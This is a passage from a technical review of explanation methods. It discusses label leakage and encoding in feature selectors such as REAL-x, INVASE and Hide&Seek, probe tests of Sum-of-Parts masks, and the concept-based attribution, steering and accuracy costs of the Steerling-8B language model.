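REAL-x also helps with a subtler kind of leakage. Troponin is a marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin level, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can pick the right image for each patient and leave out troponin, because the choice of image already shows whether the level was abnormal. Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training favours such omissions. In simulated data where the sign of one feature decided which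 of the others mattered, REAL-x always selected the deciding feature, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

This remedy lets REAL-x avoid a learned code, but REAL-x can predict poorly from short explanations. This is because its predictor must work with every possible subset of features and is trained on examples that keep about half of them, while a good explanation may keep only a few.

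### A definition of encoding

Any useful selector chooses different features for different inputs, so variation in the selection is not in itself a fault. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define when it becomes one. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the explanation selects the set $v$ and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections and values $a$ that occur with positive probability,

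$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a).$$

The choice of features carries extra information when someone who already knows the selected values learns more about the label from the fact that the explanation selected them. If this never happens, a user can interpret the explanation from the values shown alone, because they contain everything it reveals about the label.

Their main example has three independent fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 1$, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 0$. The explanation selects $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, so it never shows $c$, which has the same role as troponin. If we know only that $a = 1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, because the label depends on $a$ only half of the time. If we also know that the explanation selected $a$, the probability rises to 0.9.

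The example also shows how hard encoding is to detect. Remove-and-retrain leaves the new model with $c$ and the coin that doesn't matter, so the model cannot predict the label better than chance, and the encoding explanation gets the best possible score. EVAL-X does better, but its result depends on the metric used to score its predictions. The table gives the accuracy and the average log-probability of the correct label, for which values closer to zero are better.

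| What the explanation selects | Log-probability | Accuracy | Encoding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ if $c = 1$, otherwise $b$ | −0.44 | 90% | Yes |
| Always $c$ | −0.69 | 50% | No |
| Always $a$ | −0.61 | 70% | No |
| $a$ and $c$ if $c = 1$, otherwise $b$ and $c$ | −0.33 | 90% | No |

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible log-probability is never encoding. The explanation in the fourth row has that score, and it includes $c$. But if an explanation may contain only one feature, the encoding explanation scores higher than both non-encoding ones.

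Accuracy is even less reliable, because the encoding explanation ties for the highest score. This probably explains an apparent conflict between the proof and earlier results. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reports that two simple encoding schemes can achieve optimal EVAL-X scores, but it describes those scores as accuracy and a measure of ranking, whereas the proof is about log-probabilities. An encoding scheme can also use words that the evaluator already treats as evidence. In a review that says "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", a selector can detect the verdict from "not great" and then highlight only "terrible". The evaluator will predict a negative review, although "terrible" describes the day.

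To measure encoding directly, Puli and colleagues use the average information that the selection adds once the values are known:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a)\big].$$

This quantity is zero exactly when the explanation is not encoding, and it is about 0.15 bits in the coin example. The researchers used this approach to develop a score called STRIPE-X, which they prove ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. An explanation that always selects the same empty corner of a photograph is not encoding, so it ranks above a largely informative explanation that leaks slightly. STRIPE-X is therefore better suited to finding leakage than to choosing the most useful explanation. They also used it to find encoding in explanations that language models wrote for film reviews.

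### Switch features

Sometimes a feature affects a model's output only through the range it falls in. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) calls this a switch feature. (The method is unrelated to the similarly named benchmark with coloured blocks.) In the paper's example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. Temperature matters every day because it determines which drinks' sales affect profit.

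A selector and predictor that train together can still leave temperature out of the explanation for warm days. The selector replaces the temperature with zero on every warm day and keeps the true temperature on cold days, so the predictor learns that zero means "warm". The predictions are as good as if the selector always kept the temperature, but the explanation for each warm day is one feature shorter, so the penalty is smaller. Joint training therefore favors this arrangement, and a user would wrongly conclude that temperature is irrelevant on warm days.

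Unlike the troponin case, this trick works even if the same features matter in every range. Suppose the same drinks counted all year but brought in different profits in warm weather. A reader could still infer the temperature from the zero, though not from the choice of drinks.

Ellinson and colleagues also prove that such a system can wrongly mark a switch feature as unimportant at least as often as the feature falls in its most common range. If 70% of days are warm, some selector and predictor can omit the temperature on 70% of days and still have a lower training loss than the honest pair. The researchers stress that the proof shows only that such a pair exists. Training may not find it, and other pairs may omit the feature even more often. In the café example, the selected drinks also reveal the weather, so a system could omit the temperature every day.

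#### Replacing features with random draws

Hide&Seek keeps joint training but changes what the predictor receives. Instead of setting an unselected feature to zero, it mixes in a value drawn at random from that feature's distribution:

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\,\hat{x}_j.$$

Here $m_j$ is a learned number between 0 and 1, and $\hat{x}_j$ is the random value. A feature counts as selected if $m_j$ is above 0.5. In the café example, the predictor would receive a plausible temperature every day, so there would be no obvious zero to act as a signal.

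Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if masks are all-or-nothing and the random values fit the selected ones, because the predictor's input then has the same distribution as real data. Their derivation treats the selected set as fixed, but the selector chooses it after receiving the input. Suppose the input is two independent fair coins, $a$ and $c$, and the label is $c$. The selector always replaces $c$ with a fresh toss, and does the same to $a$ only when $a \neq c$. The predictor still receives two independent fair coins, as in the real data, but the first now matches the label 75% of the time instead of 50%.

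This leak is less attractive than the zero code because it conveys the label imperfectly and requires selecting $a$ half of the time, while selecting the single feature $c$ would give the exact answer. Random draws therefore remove a free signal, but the selection can still reveal information.

Experiments by Ellinson and colleagues on three simulated datasets support the practical claim. In each dataset, the sign of one feature, the switch, decides which other features matter. Each sign is equally likely, so the bound is 50%. INVASE identified the switch about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%, while REAL-x and Hide&Seek had medians of 100%. But the rate can fall well below 50%, as in a run with slightly correlated features where INVASE found the switch only 6% of the time.

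They also created artificial labels for the records of 30,000 credit card clients, using the same formulas. The switch was age, and the other relevant features were highly correlated bills and payments. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of relevant features that the method found, and the second is the percentage of its selections that were wrong.

| Data | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-x |
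|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, first formula | 99 / 4 | 90 / 4 | 98 / 15 |
| Simulated, second formula | 97 / 3 | 83 / 1 | 88 / 9 |
| Simulated, third formula | 98 / 4 | 90 / 9 | 91 / 4 |
| Credit, first formula | 87 / 34 | 58 / 31 | 63 / 35 |
| Credit, second formula | 96 / 28 | 80 / 28 | 79 / 41 |
| Credit, third formula | 87 / 39 | 73 / 31 | 48 / 38 |

On the simulated data, leakage explains almost all of INVASE's shortfall. With only its mistakes about the switch feature corrected, INVASE found at least 99.8% of the relevant features.

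The credit results are more mixed. Hide&Seek found the most relevant features, but about a third of its selections were wrong. For one credit formula without a switch, INVASE made no mistakes, while Hide&Seek found 67% of the relevant features and got 26% of its selections wrong. So preventing leakage doesn't guarantee a correct explanation when features are strongly correlated. The two methods predicted the clients' actual defaults about equally well, but nobody knows the correct features for those predictions.

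### Features outside every group in SOP

Each of SOP's masks keeps 39 of a photograph's 196 patches, so there are more than $10^{41}$ possible masks, far more than are needed to encode 1,000 classes. Making the masks binary prevents an unselected patch's values from leaking through, but the patch can still leak information by affecting which groups are chosen.

The frozen backbone makes a learned code less likely. In L2X, the predictor can learn that a pixel in a certain position means "seven". SOP's backbone was trained before the generator existed, so it can't learn new meanings for the masks. Jethani and colleagues tested a version of REAL-x that trains the predictor before the selector, and it performed about as well as the standard version. SOP trains its parts in the same order, but without the random masks that train REAL-x's predictor to rely on values.

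A frozen network can also respond to the shape of a mask without having learned a code. Zhang and McMillan's optimiser found masks that made classifiers, including a vision transformer, assign a chosen class to an all-black image. SOP's generator doesn't run such a search for each photograph, and its masks are more restricted, but its training rewards masks that the backbone responds well to.

Moreover, the group selector trains together with the generator. It computes the aggregation weights from the backbone's hidden vectors for the masked groups, and these vectors may contain traces of the masks' shapes. Jethani and colleagues warn that when a network outputs the parameters of a linear model for each input, those parameters can encode the answer. SOP's aggregation weights are parameters of this kind, but they can encode only a limited amount, because for each class they can only average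 the predictions that the backbone has already made.

Freezing the backbone does not prevent the troponin kind of leakage, because that kind needs no code. Suppose each photograph contains a dog and a cat, and a coloured mark in the corner determines which animal is the correct answer. The generator can learn to form its groups around the dog when the mark is red and around the cat when it is blue. The backbone then correctly recognises whichever animal it receives. When the mark is red, SOP's explanation assigns the whole prediction to the dog's patches. The mark gets no weight because it is in no group, even though changing it to blue changes the answer from "dog" to "cat".

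The contributions in this example are still exact, and the backbone did recognise a dog, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model ignored the mark. An auditor checking whether a hospital tag affected a diagnosis from an X-ray could make the same mistake.

### Predicting the class from the masks

You et al. tested for leakage by training probes to predict a photograph's class from its mask alone. With 1,000 classes, random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. They trained three kinds of probe and ran the same test on masks from other methods. The table shows selected results, including those for FullGrad, a gradient-based method whose masks led to the highest probe accuracy.

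| Source of the masks | Convolutional probe | Linear probe | Transformer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOP | 0.10% | 2.62% | 0.07% |
| LIME | 0.10% | 2.58% | 0.13% |
| SHAP | 0.17% | 0.15% | 0.11% |
| BagNet | 0.06% | 0.15% | 0.28% |
| FRESH | 2.55% | 3.61% | 0.08% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.38% | 3.41% | 0.10% |
| FullGrad | 13.40% | 2.95% | 0.16% |

The main text of the SOP paper gives the convolutional results and concludes that SOP's groups don't leak information about the label. The linear result, in an appendix, contradicts this conclusion if it means that the groups leak no information at all. On 1,000 photographs, an accuracy of 2.62% would mean about 26 correct answers, while guessing would get about one. That difference is very unlikely to be luck. The masks therefore contain some information about the class, though far too little to account for SOP's accuracy of about 73% on its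 own.

The table also shows why a failed probe is weak evidence that masks lack information. The transformer probe was right only 0.16% of the time on FullGrad's masks, but the convolutional probe reached 13.40% on masks from the same method, so the information was there and the transformer failed to learn it. Similarly, the convolutional probe missed information that the linear probe found in SOP's masks. The linear probe also separates SHAP and BagNet, at 0.15%, from the other methods in the table, although You and colleagues say that the linear and transformer probes don't differentiate between methods. Their description is fair for the transformer results.

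*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) counts a fact as encoded in a representation if the two share information, whether or not anyone can extract it. Puli and colleagues use the word more narrowly. The paper treats decodability as dependent on the kind of probe, and use as a property of the model that makes the prediction. If a probe fails, we know only that this kind of probe, with this training, did not extract the class. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the backbone or the group selector uses it.

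Even a perfect probe would measure something different from what Puli and colleagues define, because it receives the masks without the selected values. This can produce both false positives and false negatives. For example, if a mask closely follows the outline of a snake, a probe may predict "snake" from the shape. But the selected patches show the same outline, so the mask may add nothing to what a user can already see.

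The opposite error, in which a probe misses encoding, matters more for SOP's guarantee. In the example with three coins, the mask reveals only $c$, which alone gives no information about the label. A probe would do no better than guessing, even though the explanation is encoding. The same happens in the dog and cat example if the animals' positions vary at random. SOP's groups could therefore pass the probe test while features outside them determined which object the backbone received.

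Changing those features is a more direct test. Let $F(x, g)$ be SOP's output for input $x$ with the masks held at $g$, and let $\Gamma(x)$ be the masks that the generator chooses, so that $f(x) = F(x, \Gamma(x))$. Suppose that $x'$ differs from $x$ only in patches that lie outside every group. With the old masks, the backbone receives exactly the same masked images as before, so $F(x', \Gamma(x)) = f(x)$. The change in the output is therefore

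$$f(x') - f(x) = F(x', \Gamma(x')) - F(x', \Gamma(x)),$$

and all of it comes from the new choice of groups. In the dog and cat example, recolouring the mark would expose the leak immediately. For ordinary photographs, an experimenter could replace the unselected patches with patches from other pictures and count how often the predicted class changes.

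## Built-in attribution in a language model

Guide Labs built attribution into Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, whereas Sum-of-Parts (SOP) converts existing networks. In its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company calls this the first model that can trace any output to the input, to concepts people understand and to its training data. The training-data tracing only retrieves similar text and doesn't measure influence. Most of the evidence comes from a later Guide Labs paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

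Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions, such as masking any one word:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \leq \xi.$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the logit of the output token $y$, $\Delta \ell_y$ is its measured change, $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change the scores predict, and $\xi$ is a tolerance. The second condition, validity, is that training included those interventions.

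Interactions between features limit how small the tolerance can be. In the AND model, if the family includes removing each input and removing both, the smallest possible tolerance is ⅓, reached when each input has a score of ⅔.

### Training on masked text

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Its training replaces random tokens with a mask token, and the model learns to predict the originals from the remaining tokens. Most language models instead learn to predict the next token from all the tokens before it, so they are not trained on text with gaps. Steerling-8B processes text in blocks of 64 tokens, and pretraining draws a separate masking rate for each block, so the model is trained on both light and heavy masking.

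*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* had already used this idea in fine-tuning by masking tokens in half of each training batch, and REAL-x trains its predictor in a similar way.

Training on gaps also gives absence a clear meaning. If $x_S$ stands for the visible tokens, the ideal prediction is

$$p(y \mid x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid x) \mid x_S\big],$$

which averages over everything the missing tokens could have been. This matches Lundberg and Lee's definition of an absent feature, but it needs no second model of how the features depend on one another, because a diffusion language model learns those dependencies itself.

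An auditor can therefore measure how much the model uses a group of words by masking the whole group and running the model again. If the output changes, unfamiliar gaps are unlikely to be the cause. Redundancy is still a problem, as in the OR model.

The input scores in Steerling-8B come from integrated gradients, computed along a path from the mask token's vector (the baseline) to the word's vector. In masked training, the model receives either a word or a mask, never a blend of the two, so training covers only the two ends of this path. Madsen and colleagues say instead that the model was trained on the states along the path. By the paper's definition, validity holds for masking a word but not for the steps in between.

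It is also uncertain whether the scores match removal effects, because the formula doesn't specify what happens to the other tokens along the path. If they stay in place, the score approximates the removal effect, which a single run with the word masked would give directly. If all the tokens move together, as in standard integrated gradients, the scores can differ from the removal effects. In the OR model, for example, each input would score ½ instead of 0. Madsen and colleagues don't report how closely their input scores match removal effects.

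### An exact sum over concepts

Steerling-8B also scores concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". At each position in the text, the transformer produces a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers. A final linear layer multiplies $h$ by a vector $W_y$ to get the logit of each possible output token. Between the transformer and this final layer, Steerling-8B has a concept layer that writes $h$ as a sum:

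$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

Each of the 33,732 named concepts has a learned vector $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. Another 101,196 concepts have vectors $U_j$ and activations $u_j$ but no names. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts leave over. Since the final layer is linear, the logit splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\, K_i \cdot W_y + \sum_j u_j\, U_j \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

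The activation acts as an aggregation weight, and $K_i \cdot W_y$ takes the place of the group's prediction. After mid-training, the second stage of training, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position.

In the following example, the hidden state has only two numbers and the output token "book" has the vector $(1, 2)$.

| Part | Calculation | Vector | Contribution to "book" |
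|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept "publishing" | 0.8 × (2, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | 3.2 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.5 × (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Residual | What is left of $h$ | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.3 |
| Total | | (2, 1.5) | 5.0 |

Unlike SOP, Steerling-8B uses the same weights for every possible output, so adding a constant to every logit doesn't change which concept seems to explain the choice between two tokens.

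Madsen and colleagues measure how much of the prediction passes through the concepts by adding the absolute values of the named total, the unnamed total and the residual term, then calculating the share that comes from the first two. In the example, this share is 4.7 out of 5, or 94%, but the named concept accounts for only 64%. The trained model averages 87.6%, which also combines named and unnamed concepts, and the paper doesn't report the named share alone.

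Ignoring signs can also make the residual seem less important than it is. If the named concepts contribute 20, the unnamed ones −18 and the residual 1, the concept share is 97%, even though the residual makes up a third of the final logit.

People can interpret some of the unnamed concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports concepts for British spelling, typographic errors and the word "you" in six languages. But there are no labels from training to check these interpretations against.

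### The role of the residual

The sum would be exact with any set of concepts, because the residual is $h$ minus the concept terms. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) includes a diagram of the model in which the concept layer removes the concept information from the hidden state and then adds it back. Replacing every concept vector in the finished model with a random one would not change the output, because the residual would change to compensate.

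The effect of switching off a concept therefore depends on whether we keep the old residual or the layer recomputes it. If we switch off "publishing" and keep the old residual, the logit of "book" falls from 5.0 to 1.8, a drop equal to the concept's contribution of 3.2. If the layer recomputes the residual, the new residual makes up the difference and the logit stays at 5.0. The contribution is guaranteed to equal the drop only when we keep the old residual.

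Training gives the concepts a larger role than the formula alone requires. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop some of the residual, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in mid-training, which pushes the model to predict from the concepts. They also train the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones miss. In a smaller test model, they removed the residual entirely, which made the concept share 100% by construction. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it, so the residual evidently carried useful information.

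A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, warns that training the activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Each concept has an exact effect on the logit when the residual is fixed. But the transformer computes $h$ first, and the activations may only describe a decision already present in $h$.

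The sum also doesn't show how the transformer got from the words to the concepts. The concept layer is part of the model's own calculation, unlike the separate probe in Xie and Al-Moubayed's study of SHAP on internal features, but each activation can depend on all the preceding text through 32 layers of computation. A contribution of 3.2 from "publishing" doesn't show which words activated that concept. To find out how much the model used a particular passage, an auditor would still have to mask it.

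### Whether the labels fit

A concept's contribution can be exact even if its label is incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of editing the concept, but a reader would not know from the label that gender was involved.

The labels came from a language model, which tagged 44 million passages of text and then named clusters of similar tags. To check the names, the researchers showed nine people lists of words typical of the passages assigned to each concept. The participants found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and judged 17% incoherent or noisy. In a second round, raters scored how well various names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts. The model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for names of similar but different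 concepts. The names therefore suit the training text, but the researchers didn't examine the concept vectors inside Steerling-8B in this study.

A separate test takes the output tokens that each concept vector raises most and has a language model rate how well they match the concept's label. After mid-training, the average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match and 4 a good match with minor noise. The same language model had named the concepts, so its ratings may repeat errors in the labels. In small test models, the average reached about 3.7 when training kept replacing predicted activations with the labelled ones half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when training phased this out.

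Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions raised the average to 3.81 and the concept share to 89.3%. However, the measure of statistical dependence between named and unnamed concepts also rose, from 1.55 to 2.86, which makes the division of credit between them less meaningful.

### Steering the model with its concepts

If a concept's vector matches its label, adding more of it should make the model write about that concept. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and, separately, for writing quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either one is low.

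| Method and stage of training | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the writing was worse. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts also failed to activate at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having received added concept vectors in training. By their definition, this intervention did not meet the validity condition.

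During mid-training, the model learned to activate an added concept and to produce words typical of it, so the later steering scores partly measure how well it learned this task. In a shorter comparison, mid-training with this practice gave a concept score of 1.24 and a quality score of 1.14, compared with 1.21 and 0.99 without it.

Even perfect steering would not confirm the concept contributions. Steering adds the vector inside the transformer, before the concept layer, so its effect passes through further nonlinear layers and can't be predicted from the exact sum. In other language models, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, and two vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one.

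Independent evidence about Steerling-8B is scarce. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested it alongside an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and replaced Steerling-8B's concept activations with chosen values. The study concludes overall that mechanistic methods can't correct language models' errors, even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. This conclusion covers several methods and isn't specifically about Steerling-8B's attribution scores. The study also describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, but only about 8% are.

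Outside researchers can run the model and mask its inputs, but Guide Labs didn't publish training code with the first release. This makes it hard to check whether a retrained model would divide its predictions among the concepts in the same way.

### The cost in accuracy

The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. To estimate its effect on accuracy, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it and fitted the curve $L = aC^{\alpha}$ to the best loss $L$ at each amount of compute $C$. Adding the layer changed $\alpha$ from −0.060 to −0.070 for ordinary language models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. They conclude that the layer reduces accuracy by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases.

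Taken literally, the more negative exponents mean that models with the layer improve faster as compute increases. Madsen and colleagues consider this misleading, because the concept layer makes up about 89% of the smallest models and worsens their performance. The main compute levels for models with the layer also span only a factor of about 30, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times the compute of the highest level. One form of the fit predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72. But the paper has no 8-billion-parameter model without the layer, so any estimate of how much the layer raises loss at that size is an extrapolation.

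Masked training can lower a model's test scores. During pretraining, the average masking rate rose from 20% to 80%, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell in the second half. In short follow-up runs, continued heavy masking gave an MMLU score of 28.0%, while drawing masking rates evenly from 5% to 95% gave 41.6%. The researchers used evenly drawn rates for the rest of training.

After mid-training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times more compute, averaged 57.8%. Steerling-8B beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but scored well below OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). These models also differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of built-in attribution. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks and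 five comparable models averaged 45.4%.
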